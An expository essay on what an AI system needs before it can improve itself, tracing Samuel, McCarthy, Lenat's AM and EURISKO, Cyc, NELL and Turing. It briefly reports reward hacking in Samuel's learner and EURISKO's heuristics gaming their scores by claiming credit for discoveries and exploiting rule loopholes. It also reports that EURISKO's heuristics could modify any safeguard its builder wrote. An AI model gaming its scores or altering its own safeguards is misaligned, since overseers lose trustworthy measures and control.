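# What an AI system must be able to do before it can improve itself: reading, learning and handling goals

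## What self-improvement means and the first list of requirements

In artificial intelligence (AI), self-improvement is a process in which a system's own outputs improve its later abilities. A checkers program does this when it plays against itself and adjusts its play according to the results. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger case in which each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. The idea is about as old as the field. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Turing proposed in 1950 that engineers write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

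Turing hoped that the child program would contain so little mechanism that people could write it easily, and he left the rest to education. Good's machine, by contrast, already surpasses every human being before self-improvement begins. The two assumed different preconditions, the abilities without which self-improvement does not start or soon stops. Researchers have proposed several: knowledge gained by reading, a general way of learning, the ability to program, explicit and stable goals, and reliable feedback. A system bootstraps when it starts from limited abilities and uses them to acquire the further ones that improvement needs. The more it can acquire this way, the less its builders have to put in beforehand.

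### Improvement and recursive improvement

Software can change itself without getting any better. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code only to escape detection, which Yampolskiy calls self-modification. He uses "self-improvement" for a program that tunes itself against a fixed measure of quality, usually with large early gains and small later ones. He reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that also "gets better at getting better". An optimising compiler, which rewrites other programs to run faster, shows how self-improvement can stall. In Yampolskiy's illustration, a compiler applied to its own source code might gain 20 per cent in speed the first time, 3 per cent the second and soon nothing at all, presumably because the faster copy contains no techniques that the slower one lacked. Buying more memory also makes a system run better without making it better at improving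 itself. For that, it would have to design a better kind of memory. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the same distinction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" for an initial system designed to understand and rewrite itself.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a system may write its own training examples, criticise its own answers or propose changes to its own code, but none of these is an improvement until it passes some criterion that stays meaningful as the system changes. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator "bounded self-refinement". They reserve "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their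 survey fall in the bounded category. This distinction differs from Yampolskiy's, because a system could in principle get better at improving itself while the same external test judged it throughout. A paper in the bounded category may therefore still bear on recursion.

Sources also differ on what counts as the "self." *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recursive improvement as something that AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure can carry out together, without any single program rewriting its own code. Yampolskiy calls the joint work of programs and people "indirect" recursive improvement, and doubts that it amounts to self-improvement while the people remain unenhanced. Under the broader definition, the software needs fewer abilities of its own, because people can supply some that it lacks.

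### The parts of a present-day system and what it can change

Most recent evidence concerns language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. The network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what it has learned. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score. The score often comes from a verifier, which is anything that checks outputs, such as a proof checker, a test suite or another model. The scaffold, often called a "harness", is ordinary program code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

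*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic system as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, which comprises prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A temporary state, X, holds the current work and normally disappears when the task ends. To improve itself, the system first runs on some tasks to produce a signal, such as a record of attempts, a critique or a proposed edit. An update rule then turns that signal into a lasting change in θ or Σ. A change in X alone does not count as self-improvement under this definition, whereas the survey by Chen and colleagues includes the revision of a draft answer. If self-improvement means a change in later abilities, Ren and colleagues' definition is better, because correcting an answer doesn't change the system unless it retains something from the correction.

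It helps to distinguish five kinds of change. Ren and colleagues include notes and tools in the scaffold, but adding a note requires much less ability than rewriting the code that runs the system.

| What changes | How long the change lasts | What it asks of the system |
|---|---|---|
| The present answer | Until the task ends | Finding a fault in a draft and mending it |
| Stored notes and tools | As long as the system keeps them | Choosing what to record, and finding it again when it matters |
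| The scaffold | Until a later edit undoes it | Programming, and testing the edited code |
| The weights | Until further training | Producing examples or attempts from which a training algorithm can learn |
| The procedure that trains the successor | Through every later model that uses it | Research: proposing a change of method and testing it by experiment |

A precondition for one kind of change therefore may not be a precondition for another. A system has to be able to program to rewrite its scaffold, but it may not need that ability for its weights to change, because an external training algorithm can change them using material the system supplies. *Recursa* (2026) describes a system that first builds up knowledge of a domain and then revises its own store of instructions, skills and memory. The system improved on tasks its developers had held back for testing, though they were still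 working on extending the method to the model and the harness. The abilities it needed were those required to keep good notes.

Research has tended to follow the same divisions. According to *SIA* (2026), some projects rewrite the scaffold around a fixed model, while others update the model inside a fixed scaffold. SIA changes both, given a task description and a verifier. One kind of change may also limit what another can achieve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that for any fixed weights there is a best result that no scaffold the model can write will exceed. This assumption is plausible, but the paper warns against taking frozen weights as proof that a system will soon level off, since the scaffold may still be opening up new kinds of program for the model to try.

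### Four meanings of "needed"

Saying that self-improvement requires an ability can mean that the system must start with it, that the system must eventually have it but can acquire it along the way, that someone or something must have it but can supply it from outside the system, or only that it helps. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, one of the first programs to learn from its own play, includes an example of each.

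The checkers program that Samuel (1959) described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position and chose its move assuming that the opponent would make the best possible replies. The score was a weighted sum of terms, each measuring a feature of the board such as mobility. Samuel wrote 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. After each move, the program compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the earlier score was too low, it gave more weight to the terms that had counted in the position's favour, and if the score was too high, it gave them less. A term that kept proving uninformative went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the next term on the list replaced it. For self-play, Samuel split the program in two.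 "Alpha" adjusted its scoring as it played, while "Beta" kept its scoring fixed during each game and took over Alpha's scoring when Alpha won. After 28 such games, people described the program as a better-than-average player.

From its first game, Samuel's checkers program needed what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, almost every line of play eventually leads to a win, so a program that only distinguishes winning from losing has no basis for choosing a quicker win. Samuel therefore lowered a score slightly for every move of delay. He reports that several early attempts at learning failed because they had not taken proper account of direction. The program acquired its weights later, as it learned. The terms came from outside the program, and Samuel could replace useless ones with new ones of his own as the work went on. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine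 Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he recalled that learning had worked without the published games of checkers masters, but that steering the weights towards the masters' moves had greatly speeded it up.

These four claims need different evidence. If researchers remove an ability and progress slows, they have shown that the ability helps. To show that a system must have it at the start, they would have to find that progress stops without it and that the system cannot acquire it along the way. Success with outside help shows less than it may seem to, because the help does part of the work that improvement requires, as with SIA's verifier and Samuel's list of terms.

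### McCarthy's five features

The computer scientist John McCarthy knew Samuel's program and thought it could not lead to general intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, a reprint of a paper for a November 1958 symposium, McCarthy (1963) granted that it is easy to make a machine learn simple changes that its programmer has anticipated. Samuel's program adjusted its weights, remembered positions from which it had lost, and varied its play when it met them again. But McCarthy wrote that no existing or proposed scheme could discover anything as abstract as the principle of the opposition. The principle is, roughly, that when the pieces come face to face it matters which side will have to give way, and that a player can work this out from the arrangement of the board.

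The reason is that adjusting the weights or exchanging one term for another only gave the program a different weighted sum of terms from the same list. If no term or combination of terms on the list captured a principle, the program could not learn it, however much it played. Samuel's program did test for the opposition, but only because he had written the test himself. He also conceded that it would be better for the program to generate its own terms, and that "no satisfactory scheme" for doing so existed.

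McCarthy listed five features that a system should have at least, if it is to "evolve intelligence of human order".

The first requirement is that the system can represent all behaviours, either by constructing any automaton or by writing programs in a general-purpose language. Samuel's program could represent only different ways of valuing a checkers position.

The second feature is that interesting changes in behaviour have a simple expression, since generality achieves little by itself. In the 1950s, R. M. Friedberg built a learner that represented behaviour as a computer program, altered the program at random and tested the result. It could in principle learn anything, but McCarthy recalled in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986) that it learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. A small change in what a program does seldom corresponds to a small change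 in its text, and most random edits break the program. McCarthy compared the difficulty to heredity by blueprint, where a mutation would usually produce a wart or parts that fail to meet. Ren and colleagues argue that natural language has eased this difficulty, because a language model can propose a change to a system in a sentence, where older methods searched through low-level code or raw weights. Of McCarthy's five requirements, this is probably the one where the field has made the most progress since he wrote.

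The third feature is that everything except the most routine behaviour can improve, including the mechanism that does the improving. Samuel's program fell short here because it improved its play but did not improve its own learning procedure. Its learning was erratic in the first series of games, so Samuel repaired the procedure himself. Among other changes, the program now introduced new terms every 32 moves instead of every eight, and Beta adopted Alpha's scoring only after Alpha had won a majority of games. Alpha's record against Beta went from 16 wins and 12 losses to 18 wins, four losses and six draws, though Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable. Because a person had to improve the learning procedure, Ren and colleagues class the program as an advanced learning system rather than a self-improving one, which is a narrower use of the term "self-improvement" than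 Yampolskiy's.

Fourth, the machine must have or develop concepts of partial success, because on hard problems outright success and failure come too rarely to learn from. Samuel's program met this requirement with a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the real goal. The proxy was the advantage in pieces, which changes many times during a game, while the result comes only once. The program learned by adjusting its present score to agree with its later score. Samuel saw that it could do this perfectly by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes and has nothing to do with playing well. He prevented this by including the piece advantage in every evaluation and not letting learning change it. Raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure is now called reward hacking.

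The last feature is the ability to create subroutines, pieces of procedure that the system can reuse as units in larger ones. McCarthy noted that a subroutine is not usually good or bad in itself, so the mechanism that selects among them needs some notion of an interesting or powerful subroutine, which may be useful only under suitable conditions. Some current systems that store libraries of skills face the same selection problem.

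The second feature, on which McCarthy concentrated, is the one related to reading. He proposed a program called the advice taker, which people would improve by making statements to it in formal logic, without needing to know how it worked inside. He held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. This still falls short of reading, since a person has to choose the statements and put them into logic. Samuel came to a similar view. In his draft epilogue, he called it a "grevious omission" (his spelling) that his program had never learned by having experts tell it how they thought. McCarthy's ultimate objective was learning from experience, which the third and fourth features serve most directly. But he wanted the advice taker to accept instruction first, because people might then be able to tell it how to learn.

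Goals are not among the five features. They enter in McCarthy's worked example, where the user wants to get from his desk to the airport. The machine receives the premise want(at(I, airport)) and follows a general rule to do whatever will bring about a wanted situation. From facts about walking and driving, it deduces that the user should first walk to the car. Reaching the car is a subgoal, an intermediate target worth reaching because it helps to reach the main one. The main goal comes from outside the machine. In Samuel's program, the goal was fixed even more firmly, by the sign of the piece advantage. Samuel observed that with the sign reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers. McCarthy did not say whether a system that can improve nearly every aspect of its behaviour should be able to revise its goals.

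He offered his features as requirements for a system that is to develop human-level intelligence, not as preconditions for self-improvement, which is a much narrower aim. Samuel's checkers program could not represent most behaviours, discover an abstraction or alter its own way of learning, but it still improved. After eight or ten hours of machine time, it played better than Samuel.

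## The case for knowledge first: learning to read

Samuel's checkers program could reweight the terms he had written for it, but it could not write new ones. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that made new concepts out of old ones, and then EURISKO, which also revised the rules it used to make them. Both stalled, and Lenat came to believe that they had started with too little knowledge. From 1984 he worked to fix this by having people enter by hand what every adult knows, until the machine had enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

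### AM and EURISKO

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that developed concepts in elementary mathematics using heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth trying. The program began with about 100 simple concepts, such as sets and operations on sets, and about 240 heuristics. Each concept was a record with named slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on. The program used the heuristics to propose tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and worked on whichever task had the best reasons in its favour.

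*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains how two of these heuristics led to AM's best-known results. When some but not all examples of one concept also belonged to another, the first heuristic defined the overlap as a new concept. AM found that the factors of some numbers form a pair, and so arrived at the primes, whose only factors are 1 and themselves. The second heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. AM restricted addition to primes, found that the sums gave the even numbers, and proposed that every even number is a sum of primes. This is roughly Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved.

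However, AM could not find new heuristics, and the ones Lenat had given it suited the fields it opened up less and less well. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes what seemed the obvious remedy, which was to store heuristics as concepts too, so that they could operate on one another. In one run, a heuristic had succeeded so often that another proposed generalising it, and EURISKO replaced an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version passed the first test of relevance more often but was useful no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, gave each some chance of being followed, and recorded how they performed. One rule it kept was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

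EURISKO's most famous success was in a war game called Traveller, where each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The program altered fleet designs, simulated battles between them and looked for rules that explained why the winner won. Most players brought about 20 large ships with one huge weapon each. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, won again in 1982 with a new design.

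It is hard to say how much of this the program did itself. EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computing time, and Lenat went through its results about every 12 hours, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone. He also acknowledged that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

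In other fields the results were mixed. EURISKO designed a small three-dimensional circuit element that computes two logical functions at once. In mathematics it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours, and Lenat agreed that 200 of them were interesting. Eleven were useful heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

EURISKO came closer than Samuel's program to meeting McCarthy's requirement that a system be able to improve its own means of improvement, since it had access to its own control code. But Lenat reports that its changes to that code always produced bugs, which he attributed partly to an inadequate mastery of programming. It did occasionally improve other parts of its code by substituting a faster function for a slower one. It also produced a heuristic that soon reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that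 whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics could modify any safeguard he wrote, he had to put a small part of the program where they could not change it.

### Why the programs stalled

Lenat's first full diagnosis concerned the language he had used to write AM's concepts. Each definition was a short program in LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is too. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout still gives a meaningful concept. AM could therefore edit definitions with little understanding of them and often get sensible mathematics. As AM built on its own concepts, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits seldom produced anything useful.

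Heuristics were harder still, because the condition or action of a single one could be more than a page of code. Lenat split them into many specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three, and the edits began to work again. McCarthy had asked for a representation in which interesting changes have a simple expression. AM had such a representation by luck, but Lenat needed about six years to construct one for heuristics.

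Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, also attribute the difficulty to representation, and ask "where the meaning really resides" in what such programs discover. AM's discovery of number shows why they might ask. According to Haase, AM had one test for whether two lists were equal and another for whether they were the same size. To connect the two tests, it replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, which made lists of the same size identical. Lenat looked at these lists of Ts and named them "Numbers". AM used the heuristic behind this step only once, and Haase argues that the heuristic could do nothing further with its own result. In his view, a discovery program stops when it cannot use its new concepts to build further ones.

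By 1987 Lenat had shifted his emphasis to knowledge. That year he published *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* with Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of expert systems, which are programs that apply the rules of thumb of human specialists. They wrote that AM and EURISKO had probably had enough methods, and were limited by how little they knew at the start. They reasoned that people learn new things by relating them to what they already know, so a program that knows little will learn slowly and struggle to tell which of its generalisations are worth keeping.

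These diagnoses call for different remedies. If representation was the obstacle, EURISKO needed better slots. If Haase was right, it needed concepts it could keep using, and if Lenat and Feigenbaum were right, it needed far more facts. Someone could have tested the last explanation by giving the same program more knowledge and changing nothing else, but I know of no such experiment.

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure, despite its interesting behaviour, because nobody had followed it up with studies of why it succeeded and why it failed. Haase rebuilt AM and EURISKO only in part. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* recounts how the code of both programs later turned up in public archives, but finding the code does not replicate the results. Lenat's own account is therefore the main evidence for AM's path from sets to Goldbach's conjecture,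 for EURISKO's winning fleets, and for the claim that a lack of knowledge stopped both programs.

### What a text takes for granted

Lenat and Feigenbaum based their case on what they called the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a system performs a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task, including facts, methods and rules of thumb. A program needs some minimum knowledge even to state a problem properly. Beyond that, each addition helps a great deal until the program reaches the level of an ordinary practitioner, after which additions mostly cover rare cases. They thought that 50 to 1,000 rules would bring a program to the practitioner's level for many practical tasks.

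The main evidence offered for putting knowledge first was Dendral, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules. For one chemical formula, the geometry of space alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how atoms bond reduced these to 14,715,814, and two further bodies of chemical knowledge reduced them to 1,074,648. Adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left only one. This is good evidence that knowledge can replace search, but weaker evidence about self-improvement, because chemists supplied the rules and Dendral's success at applying them does not show that it could have learned more.

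Lenat and Feigenbaum also suggested that intelligence requires no sophisticated, undiscovered method of reasoning. In their view, deduction, induction and analogy were understood well enough, and a strategy for choosing among them was itself a piece of knowledge. If so, self-improvement did not depend on first finding a better general way of learning.

Expert systems had plenty of specific knowledge, but they failed abruptly outside their specialities. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a rusty car had measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis was that people avoid such mistakes in unfamiliar situations by falling back on more general knowledge or drawing an analogy with something specific from a distant field. An engineer with a strange circuit may think of leaks in water pipes, or try switching it off and on. Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that they had less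 evidence for this than for the Knowledge Principle, which is why they called it a hypothesis.

Reading depends on the same broad knowledge. One of Lenat and Feigenbaum's examples is the sentence "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York." English grammar leaves open whether the speaker or the statue was flying. A reader can tell it was the speaker because they know how big the statue is and that people travel by air. Similarly, someone who reads that Napoleon died and Wellington was saddened can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon, though the text doesn't say so. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that writers take for granted hundreds of thousands of such things, perhaps a few million. A program could not learn them from the text, because writers leave out what everyone already knows.

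The case for entering knowledge by hand depends on that last step, which is weaker than it looks. One writer may leave out a fact that another mentions in passing, and many sentences reflect a fact without stating it. A program that read enough text might learn much common knowledge from these mentions and indirect signs without fully understanding any one sentence. Lenat and Feigenbaum had good reason to think that a program needs background knowledge to understand a text, but it doesn't follow that people have to enter that knowledge first.

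McCarthy worried instead about whether a program could absorb new kinds of knowledge at all. Mycin, an expert system for infections, did not represent events happening in time, so it could not plan a treatment. McCarthy doubted that adding rules would fix this, and guessed that such a program would need a new foundation, though it might be able to keep its old rules. He also asked how a system would combine knowledge of two subjects it had never connected. Someone who knows about horses and about children's birthday parties can work out what might go wrong if a horse comes to the party. McCarthy thought combining knowledge this way required logic or something equivalent.

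*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* partly answers both points. When something proved awkward to represent, Lenat's team would add new kinds of slot, and it was already working hard on time, space and belief. For unconnected subjects, the paper relied mainly on analogy. By 1989 Lenat's system had about two dozen specialised methods of inference, some of them logical. This was a practical response to McCarthy's question about foundations, which the team would settle by building the system and seeing whether it had to be rebuilt.

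### The predicted crossover

Lenat started building the Cyc system in September 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) set out a ten-year plan to build a large store of everyday knowledge. The staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence. They entered the facts it stated but cared more about what its writers had assumed. For instance, if a sentence says that a process uses up coke to turn ore into metal, the reader can infer that the metal is worth more than the coke or the ore. The staff would enter that, and then the more general rule that commercial products are worth more than what goes into them.

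Lenat and Feigenbaum expected progress in three stages. First, people would enter knowledge by hand at a roughly constant rate. Next, the program would read, slowly at first and faster as it learned more, until reading overtook hand entry. Finally, once it knew everything people know, it could learn more only through its own research. They did not know whether discovery would then speed up or slow down. The second stage is recursive self-improvement in the sense used here, since each fact learned makes the next one easier to learn, but it ends when the program has nothing new left to read.

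An invented example shows how the crossover would work. Suppose entering a fact by hand always takes a person ten minutes. When the program learns a fact by reading, a person spends one minute on a final check, but each sentence relies on ten facts that its author left out. For each of these that the program lacks, it misreads the sentence and a person spends five minutes correcting the mistake. If the program already knows a share *k* of what authors assume, a fact learned by reading takes 1 + 5 × 10 × (1 − *k*) minutes of a person's time.

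| Share of assumed facts already known | Misreadings per sentence | Minutes per fact, by reading | Minutes per fact, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 26 | 10 |
| 70% | 3 | 16 | 10 |
| 82% | 1.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 98% | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |

In this example the crossover comes when the program knows 82 per cent. If each misreading took 20 minutes to correct, it would come at 95.5 per cent, so the timing depends heavily on how long errors take to correct. It also depends on how fast hand entry becomes. Cyc's staff often copied an existing entry and edited it, which got easier as the system grew. If that cut hand entry from ten minutes to five, the crossover would come at 92 per cent.

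Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a system would need between 20 and 50 per cent of common knowledge. Their argument concerned conversation and analogy, where a listener can miss some references and still follow. Reading without help is more demanding. If a sentence relies on three facts that writers assume, a program that knows half of all such facts has only a one-in-eight chance of knowing all three, provided it is equally likely to know each one.

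They estimated that all common knowledge would fill about a million frames, each a record for one concept. One of the estimates behind this figure, from Marvin Minsky, assumed that people form four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. The work would take about two centuries of one person's labour, or a decade for a team, and cost $50 million.

Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, gave a more exact forecast. Cyc then had about half a million entries, and he expected it to have about 5 million by the middle of 1990 and about 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he thought, it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts. He jokingly answered the question in his title with a date, 1 September 1994.

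He had some grounds for confidence. The team had feared that different people would enter the same fact under different names, or use one name for different things. Instead, he reported, the basic concepts were converging and each new fact took less work to enter. But this was evidence about entering facts by hand, while the forecast depended on how well Cyc would read.

The predicted date passed without the crossover. Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed several hopes that they thought would fail, among them "If only our neural net were big enough." Neural networks did become big enough to learn a great deal of common knowledge through pretraining on text, without starting from a hand-built store. This is strong evidence against the claim that people must enter the knowledge first, but it does not refute their more plausible claim that a system learns faster when it knows more.

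### NELL: a reader that feeds on itself

Before language models took over this work, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested more directly whether a program could improve its own reading. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) described an early version of their program, NELL. Each day, NELL had to extract facts from the web and learn to do so better than the day before.

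NELL began with far less than Cyc. Its builders supplied a set of categories and relations, about a dozen examples of each, access to the web and occasional help from people (Mitchell, *Never Ending Language Learning*, 2014). When Mitchell wrote, NELL had been running day and night since 12 January 2010.

NELL had several ways of finding facts. One used the words around a name, another used the layout and addresses of web pages, and a third used the form of the name itself. Suppose that NELL knows a dozen cities. It might find that their names often follow "mayor of", look for other names in the same position, and propose these as cities too. A separate component weighed the evidence for each candidate and decided which to accept as beliefs. According to Mitchell and Betteridge, in *Never Ending Learning*, NELL accepted at most 250 new names per category in each round. It accepted a relation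 only if it was confident in it and the things related were of the right type, so it would reject a claim that a company was the mayor of a city. Each method then retrained on the enlarged collection before the next round.

After 67 days NELL had more than 242,000 beliefs, of which an estimated 74 per cent were correct. A few hundred categories and relations with a dozen examples each would have given it only a few thousand facts to start with, so most of this knowledge came from reading.

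That is a success for a program that started with so little, and it suggests that a reader can begin without most common knowledge. NELL could manage with less because it did not have to understand any particular sentence. If one page was too difficult, another might state the same fact more plainly.

Errors matter more here than in an ordinary database because NELL trained its readers on its own beliefs, including the false ones. If 26 per cent were wrong, it had about 63,000 false beliefs. If it once accepted a country as a city, for example, it might learn that cities follow the words "president of" and then accept more countries as cities. The limits on new beliefs and the type checks would slow this down, and people could correct some mistakes, but the collection could still grow while NELL became less accurate at judging new beliefs. Whether NELL met its second task therefore depends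 on how accurate each new batch of beliefs was. The overall figure of 74 per cent does not show this, because accurate early batches could hide a later decline.

NELL also read in a narrower sense than Lenat and Feigenbaum had in mind. It could learn that a name belonged to a category or that a listed relation held between two names, which is much less than working out from a sentence about Napoleon's death that Wellington was still alive. NELL's builders had chosen the initial categories and relations, much as Samuel had chosen his terms, and adding beliefs that used them did not by itself give NELL a new way to describe the world.

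## The case for a general learning mechanism first

NELL's builders chose both its categories and its methods of learning. An older proposal is to build a machine that can learn almost anything, give it very little knowledge to start with, and let teaching and experience supply the rest. Turing set out this plan in 1950, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, defends a version of it today.

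### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) came to the idea of a machine that learns by estimating how long it would take to write the whole program by hand. He wanted a program that could pass for a person in a written conversation, and thought a billion binary digits of storage should be enough. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could finish in fifty years if they never had to throw any work away.

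Turing thought it would be quicker to program a child's mind and educate it than to program an adult's mind directly. He reasoned that an adult's mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Someone who programs the adult has to write out the results of all three, but someone who programs the child has to write only the first. Turing assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimates this at a fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, which is less than 1 per cent of the 3,000 years of labour needed to program the adult directly. Hall also points out that adults can still learn. A complete program for an adult mind would need the ability to learn, so programmers might as well write that part first.

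The amount of work saved depends on how much a child's mind already contains. Turing compared it to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He presented this as a hope and gave no evidence for it. He also did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing likened this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it. His estimate does not include the work of this search, which could be most of the total.

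Turing thought that teaching a machine would take more than rewards and punishments. A pupil taught only this way gets little more than a yes or no from each signal. Suppose a machine has to learn a poem of 100 words, each from a vocabulary of about 1,000. Even if it guesses efficiently, it needs about ten answers to identify each word, so it needs about 1,000 answers for a poem that the teacher could dictate in a minute. Turing therefore wanted a separate channel for language. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, and could then teach it with far fewer rewards and punishments.

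### Being told before learning

McCarthy held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it, so he wanted to build in the ability to be told things, which Turing's machine might acquire by training. He thought a machine could probably discover an abstraction only if it had a fairly simple way to represent it. Language was the only way he knew to express abstractions, so he wanted a machine that reasoned in sentences. A person can tell such a machine any abstraction it can represent in a sentence, so if nobody can tell it an abstraction, the machine probably has no simple way to represent that abstraction and little chance of finding it by trial and error.

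He also wanted people to instruct the machine mainly with facts rather than orders, as they instruct one another. An order such as "turn left" takes effect quickly and requires no earlier knowledge, but it changes only one action. A fact such as "the bridge is closed" can change every plan that involves the bridge, because the machine can combine it with what it already knows. People can also add facts later, as they think of them.

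Turing and McCarthy therefore disagreed more about what has to come first than about how to teach. Both wanted to use language, and Turing allowed that a child machine might have a complete system of logic built in. But he also thought a simpler machine might learn to obey language through rewards. McCarthy wanted the machine to accept statements from the start and learn from experience later.

McCarthy's principle is true if "being told" includes having someone set the machine's internal numbers by hand. Samuel could have typed in the weights that his checkers program learned. But then the principle is little help in building a learner. If "being told" means receiving a sentence, later systems are counterexamples. Neural networks learned to recognise speech and images although nobody could have explained to them how in sentences, and language models learned from text before they could reliably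 follow instructions. A system can therefore learn to take instruction along the way. Instruction is still very useful, since a minute of dictation can replace a thousand trials.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Turing also asked whether a machine given one idea could keep producing more. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. If each idea prompts *r* further ideas on average, the total, counting the first idea, averages 1 + *r* + *r*² + …. For *r* below 1, this comes to 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. Once *r* reaches 1, the critical point, the total has no limit. Turing thought most human minds were below the critical point and a few were above it.

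Many researchers came to doubt that a machine could improve itself without limit. Hall reports that they called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". For decades, learning programs, including EURISKO, had stopped improving at disappointingly low levels. Hall asked whether this must be true of every possible program. He uses "universality" for a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. A machine could have human intelligence without being universal, since it might build another machine as intelligent as itself and get no further. Running it a thousand times faster would only make it reach the same limit sooner.

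One of Hall's three arguments against universality concerns animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but only certain kinds of concept, and chimpanzees will never build an artificial chimpanzee mind. People may have a limit too, since they learn fastest in childhood, in well-defined phases, and then settle into a fairly static understanding of the world. This puts the burden of proof on those who believe in unlimited learners, but it is a generalisation from existing brains.

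The argument from experience against unlimited improvement is based on the limits of earlier programs. Those that learned from experience could learn only within an area their builders had marked out, while more general programs "learned" only when people programmed them. This was a reasonable summary of the first fifty years of AI, but language models now learn from text and work across many subjects. Although they have not shown unlimited improvement, they make the failures of older programs weaker evidence that it is impossible.

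The third argument depends on inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same observations. An example adapted from *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) shows why every learner needs such a bias. Suppose a newcomer wants to know which buses go to the university. Buses are yellow or green and have one of five route numbers, so there are ten kinds. The newcomer has seen a yellow 19 reach the university, and a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 go elsewhere. Each of the other seven kinds may or may not go there, so 2⁷ = 128 rules fit these observations. Under exactly 64 of them, the green 19 goes to the university. A newcomer with no preference among the rules can therefore only guess whether it does.

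A learner that assumes only the number matters can predict at once that the green 19 goes there too. That assumption is usually good, but if the green 19 goes to the airport, a learner that cannot represent rules about both colour and number will never get the routes right. As Hall describes the general argument, a stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower, so any learner fast enough to be useful will have limited generality.

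The bus example shows that a learner must prefer some rules to others, but not that this preference must be permanent or rule anything out. A learner could try rules about number alone first, then rules about number and colour if those failed. It would learn some things more slowly, but it could still learn them.

### Hall's case for open-ended learning

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised a prediction method that takes this approach to its limit. The method considers every program that could have produced the data seen so far. It gives a program of *n* binary digits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra digit halves the weight, and combines the programs' predictions using these weights. After 010101, a short program that repeats "01" gets much more weight than a long one that prints those six digits and then something else. The method has a strong bias towards short programs, but it excludes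 no pattern that a program could produce.

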